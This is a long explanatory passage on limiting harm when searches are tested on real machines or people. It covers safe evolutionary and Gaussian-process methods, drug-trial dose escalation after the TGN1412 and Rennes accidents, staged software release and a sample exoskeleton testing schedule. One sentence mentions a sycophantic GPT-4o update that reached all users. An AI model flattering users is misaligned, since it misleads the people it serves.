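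In the hardest problems, the effect of each setting depended on many others, so one change could spoil a good combination. A few settings also affected the score far more than the rest, so a mistake in one of them was usually serious. On these problems, a conventionally configured search lost all its units after about 25 generations on average.

A search can lose all its units even if the failure rate is not very high. If every run carried a 15 per cent risk of failure, 30 units would last about 25 generations. For half of them to be left after 200 generations, the risk would have to be about 0.35 per cent.

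The table shows the average best score on one of the hardest types of problem.

| Version of the search | Failures are harmless | Failures destroy units |
|---|---|---|
| Separate searches, each improving its own candidate | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Moderate selection, one change per candidate | 0.730 | 0.702 |
| Strong selection, one change | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| Strong selection, two changes | 0.729 | 0.677 |
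| Strong selection, one change, half the pairs of parents mixed | 0.727 | 0.694 |
| Every candidate copied from the single best parent, one change | 0.721 | 0.710 |

The separate searches did best when failures were harmless and worst when they were lethal, while copying only the best parent did the opposite. Variety helps a search escape mediocre solutions, but it also produces candidates far from anything that has survived. Strong selection means that each parent is the best of four randomly drawn candidates, compared with the best of two for moderate selection. All the versions except the separate searches used plus selection across the whole population, which keeps good parents (elitism). On a less rugged problem, mixing a quarter of the pairs did no harm, so the advice is to use little or no mixing.

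Changing exactly one setting also worked better than the more usual method, which gives each of the 50 settings a 2 per cent chance of changing. With strong selection and no mixing, switching to exactly one change lowered the lethal score from 0.707 to 0.690. Both methods make one change on average, but the usual one makes two or more changes in about 26 per cent of candidates. That rises to about 42 per cent of the candidates that actually run, because the search skips unchanged copies.

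Two other findings depend on treating a lost unit as only a lost opportunity to test. With a fixed total of 6,000 evaluations, large populations did better over a few generations than small populations did over many, so Allmendinger and Knowles recommend spending money on more units rather than on longer testing. They also tested a program that learned when to change the search's settings, and one successful strategy was to add randomness only near the end, if enough units were left. Adding randomness late makes sense for capsules that nobody will need afterwards, but people wearing exoskeletons would deserve as much protection in the last generation as in the first.

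### Mutations that limit the change in behaviour

For neural networks, where small changes to the weights can have large effects, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build on a remedy that Lehman and others proposed in 2018, which is to make smaller changes to the weights that matter more:

change to a weight = random noise / sensitivity of the actions to that weight

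To find the sensitivity, the program feeds a set of recorded situations through the network and calculates how strongly the actions respond to each weight. Suppose raising one weight by 1 turns a robot's steering by 10 degrees, and raising another by 1 turns it by 0.1 degrees. Adding random noise of 0.5 to each weight would turn the steering by 5 degrees for the first and 0.05 degrees for the second. Dividing the noise by each weight's sensitivity changes the weights by 0.05 and 5 instead, so each turns the steering by about half a degree. A weight that seems to have no effect would get an enormous change, so the program sets a minimum sensitivity.

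Marchesini and colleagues calculate the sensitivity from unsafe situations that the robot has already met. Near known hazards, the mutated policies therefore vary in what they do but stay close to the original. The calculation ignores direction, so it doesn't show which action would be safer; the selection step determines that. At intervals, the program makes several mutated copies of the current policy, tries them in a simulator, and keeps those that earn at least as much reward with no more unsafe behaviour. From these it chooses the one that breaks the fewest hand-written rules, such as turning or backing away when a hazard is close in front.

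Over ten repetitions of each simulated navigation task, this method earned about as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning and behaved unsafely much less often. On one task, Marchesini and colleagues also tried plain random mutations, and mutations scaled by sensitivity in arbitrary situations. Both versions earned less reward and behaved less safely than ordinary reinforcement learning without mutations, so on that task the method's advantage depended on its record of unsafe situations.

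On a real machine, that record would have to come from simulated crashes or past near misses, since collecting it during the search would require accidents to happen. The method also assumes that the mutated copies can run in a simulator. But an operator can adapt the idea into a quick check before any real run by feeding recorded situations to the parent and the candidate, comparing their actions, and rejecting the candidate if the actions differ too much. The check covers only the situations in the record, and even a small change in behaviour can be dangerous, as with the delivery robot's speed.

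### Violation avoidance

Car engines have many electronic settings, and building an accurate model for tuning them is laborious. Kaji (2008), in *Automotive Engine Calibration with Experiment-Based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, ran evolutionary searches on real engines instead. Some settings can damage the engine or the measuring instruments, so Kaji, Ikeda and Kita (2009), in *Avoidance of constraint violation for experiment-based evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, added a rule called violation avoidance. Before testing a new candidate, the program finds the nearest candidate already tested. If that neighbour was unsafe, the program discards the new candidate and draws another.

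The operator can make the rule stricter or looser by dividing each distance by a weight, with one weight for safe neighbours and another for unsafe ones. Suppose a new candidate is at distance 2 from a safe neighbour and 3 from an unsafe one. With equal weights, the safe neighbour is nearer, so the candidate runs. If the weight is 0.5 for safe neighbours and 1 for unsafe ones, the distance of 2 counts as 4, the unsafe neighbour becomes nearer, and the program draws another candidate.

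Violation avoidance works with any evolutionary algorithm and needs no Lipschitz constant, but it rejects nothing until the first unsafe candidate has run, because until then every neighbour is safe. If the safety budget is zero and the search starts only from safe seeds, that first unsafe candidate ends the search, so the rule never has any effect. An operator could partly fix this by adding examples already known to be unsafe, perhaps from a simulator or past breakdowns.

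The rule also has no limit on distance, so a candidate far from everything tested may still run if its nearest neighbour is safe. Under the Lipschitz rule, one safe result clears only the candidates close to it. Kaji and colleagues were mainly trying to prevent extreme violations that could break equipment, and a loose rule may be enough for that.

### Comparing evolutionary and Gaussian process methods

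Kim and colleagues' 2022 benchmark was the first to compare the two approaches directly. They tested violation avoidance, the same evolutionary search without it, SafeOpt, and three relatives of SafeOpt. They ran each search 20 times, with 100 evaluations per run. The measurements were slightly noisy, and one score again measured both performance and safety. They used two test functions with two settings each, one function with a single peak and the other with four peaks of different heights.

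Violation avoidance was only slightly safer than the search that ignored safety, and on the single-peak function the two behaved almost identically. Starting both evolutionary searches with ten safe seeds instead of two led to more unsafe evaluations, although it made most of the Gaussian process methods safer. The evolutionary searches used one population member per seed, so more seeds also meant a larger population and wider exploration.

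Mixing parents probably contributed, because two safe parents can produce an unsafe child even when the safe region has a simple shape. In the single-peak test, the safe region was a circle with a radius of about 1.26 around the peak. Parents at (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1) are both safe, but a child that takes the larger value from each is at (1.1, 1.1), which is 1.56 from the peak, so it is unsafe.

The same mixing probably helped on the function with four peaks. When the seeds were near two of the lower peaks, the evolutionary searches could find the highest one, even when unsafe ground separated all four. The highest peak combined the first setting of one lower peak with the second setting of the other, so a child could land near it in a single jump. Real machines are unlikely to have peaks arranged this way. The jump also passed over unsafe ground without any evidence that the place where it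 landed was safe. When all the seeds were near an isolated lower peak, none of the methods escaped from it.

The Gaussian process methods were mostly safer but often got stuck. SafeOpt and its closest relative barely improved on their seeds in the four-peak test. Kim and colleagues had given them the correct Lipschitz constant for the whole search area, but the function's slope along either setting reaches about 170 at the edges and stays below 20 between the peaks. A constant large enough for the edges therefore limits the methods to steps less than an eighth as long as a constant fitted to the area between the peaks would allow.

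A version of SafeOpt without the constant made no unsafe evaluations on this function, but it quickly settled on one peak. Modified Safe-UCB, the other method without the constant, always tries the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate among those it classifies as safe. It found the highest peak when a safe path led there, but it made many unsafe evaluations, so using a Gaussian process does not by itself make a search cautious.

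With a safety budget of zero, violation avoidance did very badly on the four-peak function because its first failure usually came early. The two methods without the constant did best on that function, while SafeOpt and the method most similar to it did best on the single-peak function. Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe in general but could become safer with better screening. Their results support the claim about safety more strongly than the one about screening, since the only screening rule they tested made little difference.

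### How safe CMA-ES works

The trouble with a single Lipschitz constant for the whole search area is that the steepest cliff anywhere limits every step. Safe CMA-ES, from Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, estimates a new constant in each generation for the area around the current cloud of candidates. It also measures distance in units that fit the cloud:

z = C^(−1/2) (x − m) / σ

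As before, m is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size and C its shape. If the cloud isn't tilted, the formula subtracts the centre from each setting and divides by the cloud's spread in that setting.

Suppose a brace has two settings, torque and timing, and a candidate scores 4 above the safety threshold. The score can fall by up to 0.5 for each newton-metre change in torque and up to 2 for each percentage point change in timing. In these units, the steepest possible slope is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, so under the Lipschitz rule a change of up to 4 / 2.06 = 1.9 newton-metres or 1.9 percentage points counts as safe.

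Now suppose the cloud has a spread of 4 newton-metres and 1 percentage point. The score can then fall by 2 per spread in either setting, so the steepest slope is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 and the safe distance is 1.41 spreads. That allows a change of 5.7 newton-metres or 1.4 percentage points, and the safe zone has about twice the area it had without rescaling. Rescaling helps here because the cloud is wide in the direction where safety changes slowly. If the spreads were the other way round, the zone would shrink to about a quarter of its original area. It would still be safe if the constant was right, but the search would move slowly.

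One generation goes like this:

1. Draw candidates from the cloud, as in ordinary CMA-ES.
2. Around each safe candidate from the last five generations, mark a safe zone with a radius of (score − threshold) / L. With several safety functions, use the smallest radius.
3. If a new candidate is outside all the zones, move it in a straight line towards the candidate whose zone is closest, and stop at the zone's edge.
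4. Run the candidates, record their objective and safety scores, and update the cloud in the usual way.
5. Fit a Gaussian process to the safety scores from the last five generations. Find the steepest slope it predicts within three spreads of the centre, and use this as the new L.

In the example, the algorithm would move a candidate drawn 3 spreads away in to 1.41 spreads. At that distance the score could fall just to the threshold, which leaves no margin if L is too low. An operator can add a margin by giving the algorithm a stricter threshold than the true limit.

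The algorithm raises L in two situations where the estimate may be unreliable. Before it has five generations of data, it multiplies L by 10^(1/N), where N is the number of results so far. After unsafe evaluations, it multiplies L by 10^v, where v is the unsafe share of the latest generation. If two of eight candidates were unsafe, L would rise by 78 per cent and every zone's radius would shrink accordingly.

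This extra caution fades with each clean generation, and fades faster when there are fewer settings. With five settings, the 78 per cent increase disappears after two clean generations. Someone running the search on people would probably want the caution to last longer, and would want to know why the violation happened before continuing.

The first generation gets extra protection. The cloud starts at the best safe seed, and the algorithm shrinks it until about 90 per cent of the draws should fall inside that seed's zone. The first value of L must be at least 100.

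### What safe CMA-ES achieved

Uchida and colleagues tested the algorithm on four standard mathematical functions with 5 and 20 settings. They repeated each test 50 times and started every search with ten safe seeds. In the first test, a candidate counted as unsafe if it scored worse than the median random candidate, and each search had 1,000 evaluations. With 5 settings, more than 75 per cent of the searches had no unsafe evaluations. There were also no unsafe evaluations in a supplementary set of searches on the same functions.

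With 20 settings, the algorithm ran unsafe candidates in the early generations on two of the four functions and only safe ones after that. The researchers attribute the unsafe runs to a shortage of data at the start. Even a linear function of 20 settings takes 21 measurements to determine, and the search had ten. The correction for small amounts of data raised L by only 26 per cent at that point.

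The minimum of 100 for the first L didn't solve the problem either, because a suitable minimum depends on the units of the safety score. On one of the functions with early violations, the slope can reach 10 million. In another test, the score's true slope was 2 in the rescaled units, so 100 was fifty times too high and the search started much too conservatively. An operator should replace the 100 with a value based on the actual machine.

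The second test put the best candidate right on the safety limit and allowed much longer searches, up to 50,000 evaluations with 5 settings and 200,000 with 20. The method's median number of unsafe evaluations was zero for every function, while the competing methods kept making more of them. However, almost half of the searches could have had a violation without changing that median. For a small safety budget, the relevant measure is the share of searches that exceed the budget.

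The safe search also needed more evaluations to reach the same quality on most functions, and almost twice as many on one function with 20 settings. The extra evaluations are usually worthwhile if failures are the main danger, but less so when even safe runs tire the participant or wear out the machine.

Real searches are much shorter than these tests, so the early generations matter most. At two minutes per evaluation, 200,000 evaluations would take 278 days of continuous walking. In the exoskeleton study with eight control laws per generation, safe CMA-ES with ten seeds would need four generations, or about an hour of walking, to collect its full set of data. The algorithm would be least reliable during that hour, though the exoskeleton's four settings are much easier to learn about than 20.

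Safe CMA-ES also did better than violation avoidance and a version of SafeOpt designed for larger problems. Violation avoidance ran more unsafe candidates at all three weights tested, and at the strictest weight it sometimes stopped because it could not find an acceptable candidate. The SafeOpt version made little progress on two of the functions. The researchers left two other versions of SafeOpt, including the original, out of this comparison because they took too long to compute as the number of settings grew.

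### A trap in the public software

Anyone can download a version of safe CMA-ES for Optuna, a program for automatic tuning. According to Optuna's *SafeCMA Sampler* page (January 2026), a separate sampler picks the first candidate of every search, by default at random and without using the safe seeds. In the page's example, half of the search range is unsafe, so the first candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe. This hardly matters in a simulation, but on a real machine the operator should replace the default sampler with one that returns a safe seed.

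The software also requires a function that returns a candidate's safety score, and it calls this function for every candidate. On real equipment, the score is available only after a run, so the function should look up the measurement from the run that has just finished. Otherwise, the machine may run each candidate twice.

### Yes-or-no choices

Safe CMA-ES needs settings that vary smoothly. Many searches consist of yes-or-no choices instead, such as whether a web page shows a certain button or whether a treatment includes a certain drug. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same approach to such problems, in a method called safe ASNG.

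The underlying search keeps a probability of "yes" for each yes-or-no choice. In each round, it draws two candidates, runs both and shifts the probabilities towards the better one. It keeps every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so every choice can still change. The distance between two candidates is the number of choices on which they differ. If a candidate's safety score is 3 above the threshold and changing one choice can lower the score by at most 1, every candidate within a distance of 3 is safe.

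Safe ASNG estimates L, the largest effect that one change can have, by fitting a model to all the results so far. The model adds up the effects of single choices and, in the smaller problems, of pairs of choices. Safe ASNG then draws 100 candidates from the current probabilities, changes each choice in turn and takes the largest predicted effect as its estimate. While it has little data, it multiplies this estimate by up to ten.

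If a new candidate is outside the safe region, the program changes some of the candidate's choices to match the nearest safe candidate until the new one is inside. When several changes would work, it selects those most likely under the current probabilities. It also ensures that the two candidates in a round differ, because comparing identical candidates would provide no information. A safe candidate always beats an unsafe one, whatever their objective scores, and if both are unsafe, the one with the smaller violation wins.

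The researchers ran each test 25 times, using problems with 10, 25 and 50 choices. In some tests, better candidates also tended to be safer, while in others the safety rule conflicted with the objective. Safe ASNG kept unsafe evaluations low in both groups, with none reported in the first. The competing methods often reached 100 unsafe evaluations, the limit at which a search ended. Even if none of the 25 searches in a test made an unsafe evaluation, the true share of searches that would make one could be as high as 11 per cent.

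Safe ASNG missed the best candidate in one of the tests where safety and the objective agreed. The score in that test was the number of "yes" choices before the first "no" in a row of 50, so later choices didn't affect the score until all the earlier ones were "yes". The search stopped at its limit of 125,000 rounds (250,000 evaluations). It did find the best safe candidate for the same objective when the safety rule conflicted with it, because that rule required "no" for some of the last choices and so shortened the run of "yes" choices needed.

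The safety functions in these tests were unusually easy to learn because they only counted the "yes" answers in one part of the candidate, so every relevant choice changed the score by exactly 1. A model that adds up the effects of single choices can represent such a function perfectly, but it can't represent a dangerous combination, such as two drugs that are harmless alone but toxic together. The tests on problems with 50 choices used this kind of model. Even the model that includes pairs of choices would miss a danger that needs three choices at once.

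One of the algorithm's corrections also carries a risk that the easy functions don't expose. If L is so high that no untested candidate qualifies as safe, safe ASNG lowers it until at least one change is possible. Suppose the best candidate is 1 above the threshold and L is 9. The Lipschitz rule allows no changes, but the correction lowers L to 1 and the search continues. This could do no harm in the tests, where scores were whole numbers and one change never lowered the score by more than 1. On a real problem, the true L might be 9, and an operator with a small safety budget should let the search stop instead.

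### Noise and real equipment

Uchida and colleagues assumed in both papers that every safety score was exact. Suppose a brace must keep the wearer's toe at least 10 millimetres from the floor. One candidate has a true clearance of 12 millimetres but is measured at 14, and L is 2 millimetres per spread. The algorithm would mark a zone with a radius of 2 spreads instead of the correct 1. At the edge of that zone, the true clearance could be as low as 8 millimetres.

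Noise may also make safe CMA-ES too cautious later on. As the cloud shrinks, so do the real differences between candidates' scores, but the measurement errors stay the same size. If the model treats every score as exact, some of those errors will probably look like steep slopes and raise L. The LoSBO rule from the previous section suggests a partial remedy, which is to subtract the largest plausible error from each score before calculating the radius. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

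Both algorithms also assume that an unsafe run still gives the operator a score, but some failures will prevent this. The safe CMA-ES paper leaves for future work both realistic problems and safety scores that drop suddenly.

Among the papers that introduced the methods in this section, only the one by Kaji and colleagues reports a test on real equipment, a diesel engine. That method did poorly in later comparisons, and the methods with the best results have been tested only on artificial functions.

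Unlike an artificial function, a real engine takes time to settle after its settings change, which distorts the next measurement. Kaji therefore used a route-planning algorithm to order each generation's candidates. Running similar candidates one after another could also protect people, because a sudden switch between two safe control laws may itself make a wearer stumble.

Before using one of these methods on real equipment, an operator can rehearse the whole search in a simulator, with realistic noise and the planned number of seeds and generations, and count how many rehearsals exceed the safety budget. If none of 300 does, the chance of exceeding it is below about 1 per cent under the simulated conditions. Repeating the rehearsals with steeper safety functions and larger errors would show how wrong the assumptions can be before the method stops protecting people.

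## Increasing exposure in steps

A candidate that passes every screen can still be dangerous. The operator can limit the damage by starting with little exposure, such as a low speed, a gentle force, a short run or a few people. Drug companies do this when they first give a new drug to humans, as do software companies when they release a new version to a small share of users.

### First-in-human trials

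The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) sets out the usual safeguards for early drug trials in humans. Researchers use animal tests to find the highest dose that causes no visible harm, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide that by a safety factor. The factor is larger if the drug is novel or if animal responses poorly predict human ones. Researchers may instead start from the smallest dose expected to have any effect in humans. For healthy volunteers, the first dose should normally be too low for the drug to have its intended effect.

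One volunteer takes the drug first, sometimes alongside another who takes a placebo. The researchers wait, review the results and only then treat the rest of the group. The next group gets a higher dose. The protocol states in advance the maximum dose increase, the maximum exposure and the events that would stop the trial.

European regulators wrote the first version of these rules after one accident and tightened them after another.

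### TGN1412: ten minutes between volunteers

On 13 March 2006, the research company Parexel gave TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, to six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Two more men received a placebo. The first dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Parexel planned to observe the first group for at least 14 days before giving the next group five times as much, but within the first group the infusions started only ten minutes apart.

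Severe headaches began about an hour after infusion, and within 12 to 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*).

The first man received the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, so all six had it in their veins by the time the first could be expected to complain. In general, if a harm takes time T to appear and treatments start at intervals of w,

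people treated before the first symptom = 1 + T / w, rounded down

With T = 60 minutes and w = 10 minutes, this gives seven people, which matches the six men who received the drug and the one man between them who received a placebo. With a two-hour interval, it gives one person.

The information available beforehand was enough to justify a longer interval. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), two of the immune system's signalling chemicals had peaked in monkeys two hours after a dose, and a third after 24 hours. An immunologist had told the ethics committee, in a letter on the drug company's notepaper, that a dangerous immune reaction was unlikely but possible. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the interval.

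The blood tests that might have confirmed the reaction went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results as the men got worse. The wait between steps therefore has to cover the time a harm takes to develop and the time needed to detect it. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that protocols state the delay for each safety test and justify the interval between volunteers.

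From May 2006, the British regulator required extra expert advice before approving a first trial of any antibody of this type, or of any drug that acted on the immune system in a new way. A government-appointed expert group then made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). One was to give the first dose of a higher-risk drug to a single person and wait long enough for any reaction to appear before treating anyone else (summarized in CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The European guideline followed in 2007.

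### BIA 10-2474: harm on the fifth day

The second accident happened in January 2016 in Rennes, France, where the research company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the brain. The trial followed the rules of the time. An expert committee of the French medicines agency, ANSM, investigated.

The trial began with single doses, which rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams without serious harm. One volunteer on the drug and one on placebo went first in each group. In the next part, volunteers took the drug every day for ten days, and everyone in a group started at once. Groups on 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 milligrams a day had no serious problems. Biotrial then waited 19 days and started six people on 50 milligrams.

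On the evening of the fifth day, one of the six volunteers went to hospital in a serious condition. The other five took their sixth dose the next morning, before the first volunteer's brain scan results were available. The first volunteer died, and two others still had neurological symptoms when they left hospital.

The committee concluded that the harm came from the total amount of drug taken over several days, probably because it built up in the brain. The volunteers who fell ill had taken 250 to 300 milligrams in all, while those in the previous group had taken 200 milligrams over ten days. Testing a single dose of 100 milligrams had therefore given little information about the effects of repeated 50-milligram doses.

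The committee also criticized the dose increases. Each daily dose had been double the previous one until the last, which was two and a half times as large, so the steps grew as the danger increased. When the final group started, the newest measurements of drug levels in the blood came from the 10-milligram group. The 20-milligram results, which would have shown that levels were rising faster than the dose, were not ready. The drug had already blocked almost all of the target enzyme at 5 milligrams, so there was little to gain from a dose ten times as large. An exoskeleton operator can likewise stop raising the torque once the wearer's energy use stops falling.

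France responded with inspections. A minister's written answer in the Assemblée nationale says that regional health agencies would have to inspect every trial site they had authorized before the end of the year. The European guideline changed in 2017:

- One volunteer should normally go first in repeated-dose groups too.
- Researchers must review results from the group immediately before, together with those from all earlier groups, before they raise the dose.
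- Steps should become smaller if drug levels rise faster than the dose.
- The exposure limit applies to the most exposed individual, because an average can hide an extreme.
- In healthy volunteers, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused stops dosing, as do two severe but non-serious ones in the same group.

Treating one volunteer first protects the others only if they wait long enough for harm to appear. In the Rennes trial, if the others had started one day later, they would each have had four doses by the time the first volunteer fell ill. Nobody knows whether four doses would have been few enough to be safe. If they had waited ten days, the full length of the course, only one person would have been exposed.

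The same mistake is possible with software. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had reached all users before the problem became clear.

### The 3+3 rule

Cancer trials usually accept more harm than trials in healthy people, because the patients are already very ill and a stronger dose may work better. Their traditional rule for raising the dose is called 3+3:

1. Give the dose to three patients.
2. If none has a serious toxic reaction, move up to the next dose.
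3. If one does, treat three more at the same dose. Move up only if none of those three has a reaction.
4. If two or more have reactions at any point, stop raising the dose. The dose below becomes the recommended one.

If the true rate of serious toxicity is p, the chance of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

The first term is the chance that none of the first three people has a reaction. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three do. The table compares this with a stricter rule, which allows moving up only if none of six treated people has a reaction.

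| True rate of serious toxicity | 3+3 moves up | Stricter rule moves up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |

The 3+3 rule therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of moving to a higher dose when the current one seriously harms 30 per cent of patients. Each decision also depends only on the three or six patients at the current dose, however many were treated before them.

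### Using all the results

The continual reassessment method, introduced in 1990, models how toxicity rises with dose. After each group of patients, it updates the model with all the results so far and picks the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a target, often about 30 per cent.

Suppose a drug has three doses, and the researchers think that one of three descriptions is true. At the start, they consider each description equally likely.

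| Type of drug | Toxicity at low dose | At middle dose | At high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 30% |

Three patients take the low dose, three take the middle dose, and none has a reaction. The chance of this is 4 per cent if the drug is harsh (0.7³ × 0.5³), 25 per cent if it is moderate and 63 per cent if it is mild. Dividing each figure by their sum gives updated probabilities of 5, 27 and 68 per cent. The estimated toxicity is now 17 per cent at the middle dose and 37 per cent at the high dose. The second figure is closer to 30 per cent, so the next group gets the high dose.

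Overdose control, a later addition, permits a dose only if the probability that its toxicity exceeds the target is at most, say, 25 per cent. In the example, the high dose is too toxic if the drug is harsh or moderate, which has a probability of 32 per cent, so the next group stays on the middle dose. SafeAPT's safety rule works in much the same way.

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) needs no model during the trial. Researchers compare the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two fixed limits, usually 23.6 and 35.9 per cent for a target of 30 per cent. They raise the dose if the rate is at or below the lower limit, lower it if the rate is at or above the upper limit, and otherwise treat another group at the same dose. For example, they stay at the same dose after one reaction in three patients (33 per cent) and raise it after one in six (17 per cent). They also permanently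 drop any dose that is very probably too toxic.

This small example allows an exact comparison of the four methods. The first column of figures is for a drug that is really moderate, so the high dose seriously harms half of the people who take it. The second is for a mild drug, for which the high dose is best. Patients come in groups of three. The last three methods treat up to 12 patients, while a 3+3 trial ends according to its own stopping rule.

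| Method | Average number of patients given the overdose | Chance of trying the high dose when it is the best |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 1.8 | 88% |
| BOIN | 1.6 | 86% |
| Continual reassessment | 1.2 | 70% |
| Continual reassessment with overdose control | 0.3 | 46% |

Overdose control prevents most of the overdoses that the other methods would cause, but it often fails to reach a good high dose within 12 patients. The comparison favors the two model-based methods, because the true drug is one of the three drugs in their model. A longer trial would also change the figures, since each extra group is another chance to try the high dose.

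None of these targets would suit a search on healthy people. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to seek the highest tolerable dose in healthy volunteers. An operator could use overdose control with stricter limits, for example by requiring 95 per cent confidence that a candidate policy harms fewer than 1 per cent of wearers. But by the rule of three, that would take about 300 independent results without harm, unless a model or simulator supplied most of the evidence.

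### Gradual release online

Software companies increase the number of people exposed instead of the dose. They give a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, check for problems and increase the share until everyone has it. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Kohavi, Tang and Xu draw on experience at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn to recommend this for controlling the unknown risks of a new feature. They also warn that increasing the share without clear principles can add risk and waste time.

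The risk of a step is the expected harm per user multiplied by the number of users exposed. If a new version crashes for one user in 200, a release to 1 per cent of ten million users causes 500 crashes, while a full release causes 50,000. A version with a hundred times the expected harm per user carries the same risk if it reaches a hundredth as many users.

Small steps also provide less information. A comparison between two versions is most precise when half of the users get each. With 1 per cent on the new version, the standard error is five times as large, so the first step can reveal a sharp rise in crashes but may miss a slow loss of users. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), a study from LinkedIn, describes the choice as a balance between speed, decision quality and risk. Li, Mao and Bojinov developed an algorithm that automatically sets the share of users at each stage to expand a release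 quickly while controlling its risk.

Microsoft's experience shows that gradual release has other weaknesses. According to *Safe Velocity* (2020), it is often slow, the first users are not typical of the rest, and the effect of a change is hard to measure. If the first users are enthusiasts with new phones, for example, their results will not reveal a crash on old phones. Choosing users at random for each step, and comparing them with users who keep the old version, solves many of these problems.

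An operator can use the rule of three to decide how fast a release can safely grow. After N users without a harm event, the rule puts the harm rate below 3/N. To keep the expected number of harm events in the next step to at most B, even at that rate, the operator can add up to N × B/3 new users. The table shows how many steps it takes to grow from 100 users to a million if no harm occurs.

| Expected harm events allowed per step | Growth in total users per step | Steps needed |
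|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 times | 3 |
| 1 | 1.33 times | 33 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 times | 281 |

Gradual release works well when the possible harms are software crashes or lost sales, where a hundred events are tolerable. When a single event may be an injury, completing a few steps without one justifies very little increase in exposure, and the operator needs other evidence that the new policy is safe.

An evolutionary search also releases many versions together. If each of 20 candidate pages goes to 1 per cent of users, a fifth of all users see an untested page. Keeping the total at 1 per cent would limit each page to 0.05 per cent of users.

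### Random candidates have no dose order

All the dose rules above assume that a higher dose of a drug is at least as toxic as a lower one. This is why clean results at a low dose support a cautious step up, and a bad result at one dose rules out all higher doses.

The candidates in a generation have no such order. Candidate 7 is not a larger amount of candidate 6, so six clean results on other candidates are no evidence that it is safe. In the drug example, clean results in six patients raised the probability that the high dose was acceptable from 33 to 68 per cent. If the three doses had been three unrelated control laws, the same results would have left the probability for the third at 33 per cent. Testing candidates 1 to 20 in sequence under a 3+3 rule would copy the procedure of a drug trial without the ordering that the procedure relies on.

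Similarity between candidates can make up for some of the missing evidence. The Lipschitz rule and Gaussian processes let one candidate's results count as evidence about its close neighbours, and an operator can run the offspring nearest to a safe seed first. However, distance from the seed is only a rough guide to risk. The delivery robot became dangerous after an 8 per cent change in one setting, and a candidate much further away might have been slower and safer.

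For a single candidate policy, the operator can usually find a quantity to increase in steps, like a dose. Duration is the most reliable choice, because a 30-minute run includes a two-minute run, so the chance that harm has occurred can't fall as the run gets longer. The number of people works the same way, because adding a person can't reduce the number already hurt.

Speed and force need more care because danger doesn't always increase with them. A delivery robot's stopping distance always grows with speed, but a bicycle is less stable when it moves slowly, and a machine may vibrate violently at a medium speed and run smoothly at a high one. A brace that pushes with half the planned force may leave the wearer's foot lower than full force would, making a trip more likely. Before using speed or force as a dose, the operator should check in simulation or on a test rig that danger increases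 with it.

The Rennes trial shows the risk of treating these quantities as interchangeable. A candidate that is safe at full force for two minutes and at half force for an hour may still be unsafe at full force for an hour.

### A schedule for one generation of 20

Suppose a search for a brace's control law produces a generation of 20 candidates. All have passed simulation, and a test rig has confirmed that lower torque is gentler. Four candidates have faults that appear within two minutes, and a fifth has a fault that takes longer to appear. The wearers use a harness throughout.

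| Step | Torque and length of run | Wearers | Candidates | Runs | Fault that first appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 30 seconds | one | 20 | 20 | push comes at the wrong moment |
| 2 | 50%, 30 seconds | the same one | 19 | 19 | toe drags on the floor |
| 3 | 100%, 2 minutes | the same one | 18 | 18 | knee bends too far |
| 4 | 100%, 2 minutes | three others, in turn | 17 | up to 51 | wearer with a short stride stumbles |
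| 5 | 100%, 30 minutes | one, then the other three | best 2 | up to 8 | tendon is sore the next morning |

Each candidate has to start at the first step, because another candidate's success is weak evidence that it is safe. The first three steps take the first wearer about 56 minutes of walking, plus rests. Faults in steps 1 to 4 appear at once, so a short pause after each run is enough to notice them. In step 5, the second wearer should not start until the first has reported back the next day. Before the first step, the operator sets the rule for dropping a candidate.

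Without the schedule, four wearers might each try all 20 candidates at full torque, which would include 16 runs of the four candidates with quick faults. The schedule reduces those 16 runs to at most five. The candidate with the mistimed push never runs above a quarter of its full torque, so the wearer feels only a nudge.

The schedule does much less for faults that appear only at full exposure. The sore tendon appears only after a long walk at full torque and a night's wait, so someone has to get hurt before the fault is found. Only two candidates reach step 5, where this can happen. The other 14 that survive step 4 may have the same fault, and if they become parents, they can pass it on to the whole next generation. To prevent this, the operator can either breed only from candidates that have completed step 5 or keep every run to two minutes until the search ends. Starting the next generation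 the same afternoon would repeat the Northwick Park mistake of going ahead before harm has had time to appear.

Rare faults are also likely to go undetected. A control law that causes a stumble in 2 per cent of two-minute runs has a 92 per cent chance of completing its four full-torque runs in steps 3 and 4 without one. Step 5 adds the equivalent of 60 more runs, and the chance of no stumble across all 64 is still 27 per cent. Other harms appear only when many robots or users are active at once. Delivery robots that may never meet in a corridor when there are two of them will do so when there are 50, and a web page that works for 1 per cent of visitors can overload the servers when everyone gets it.

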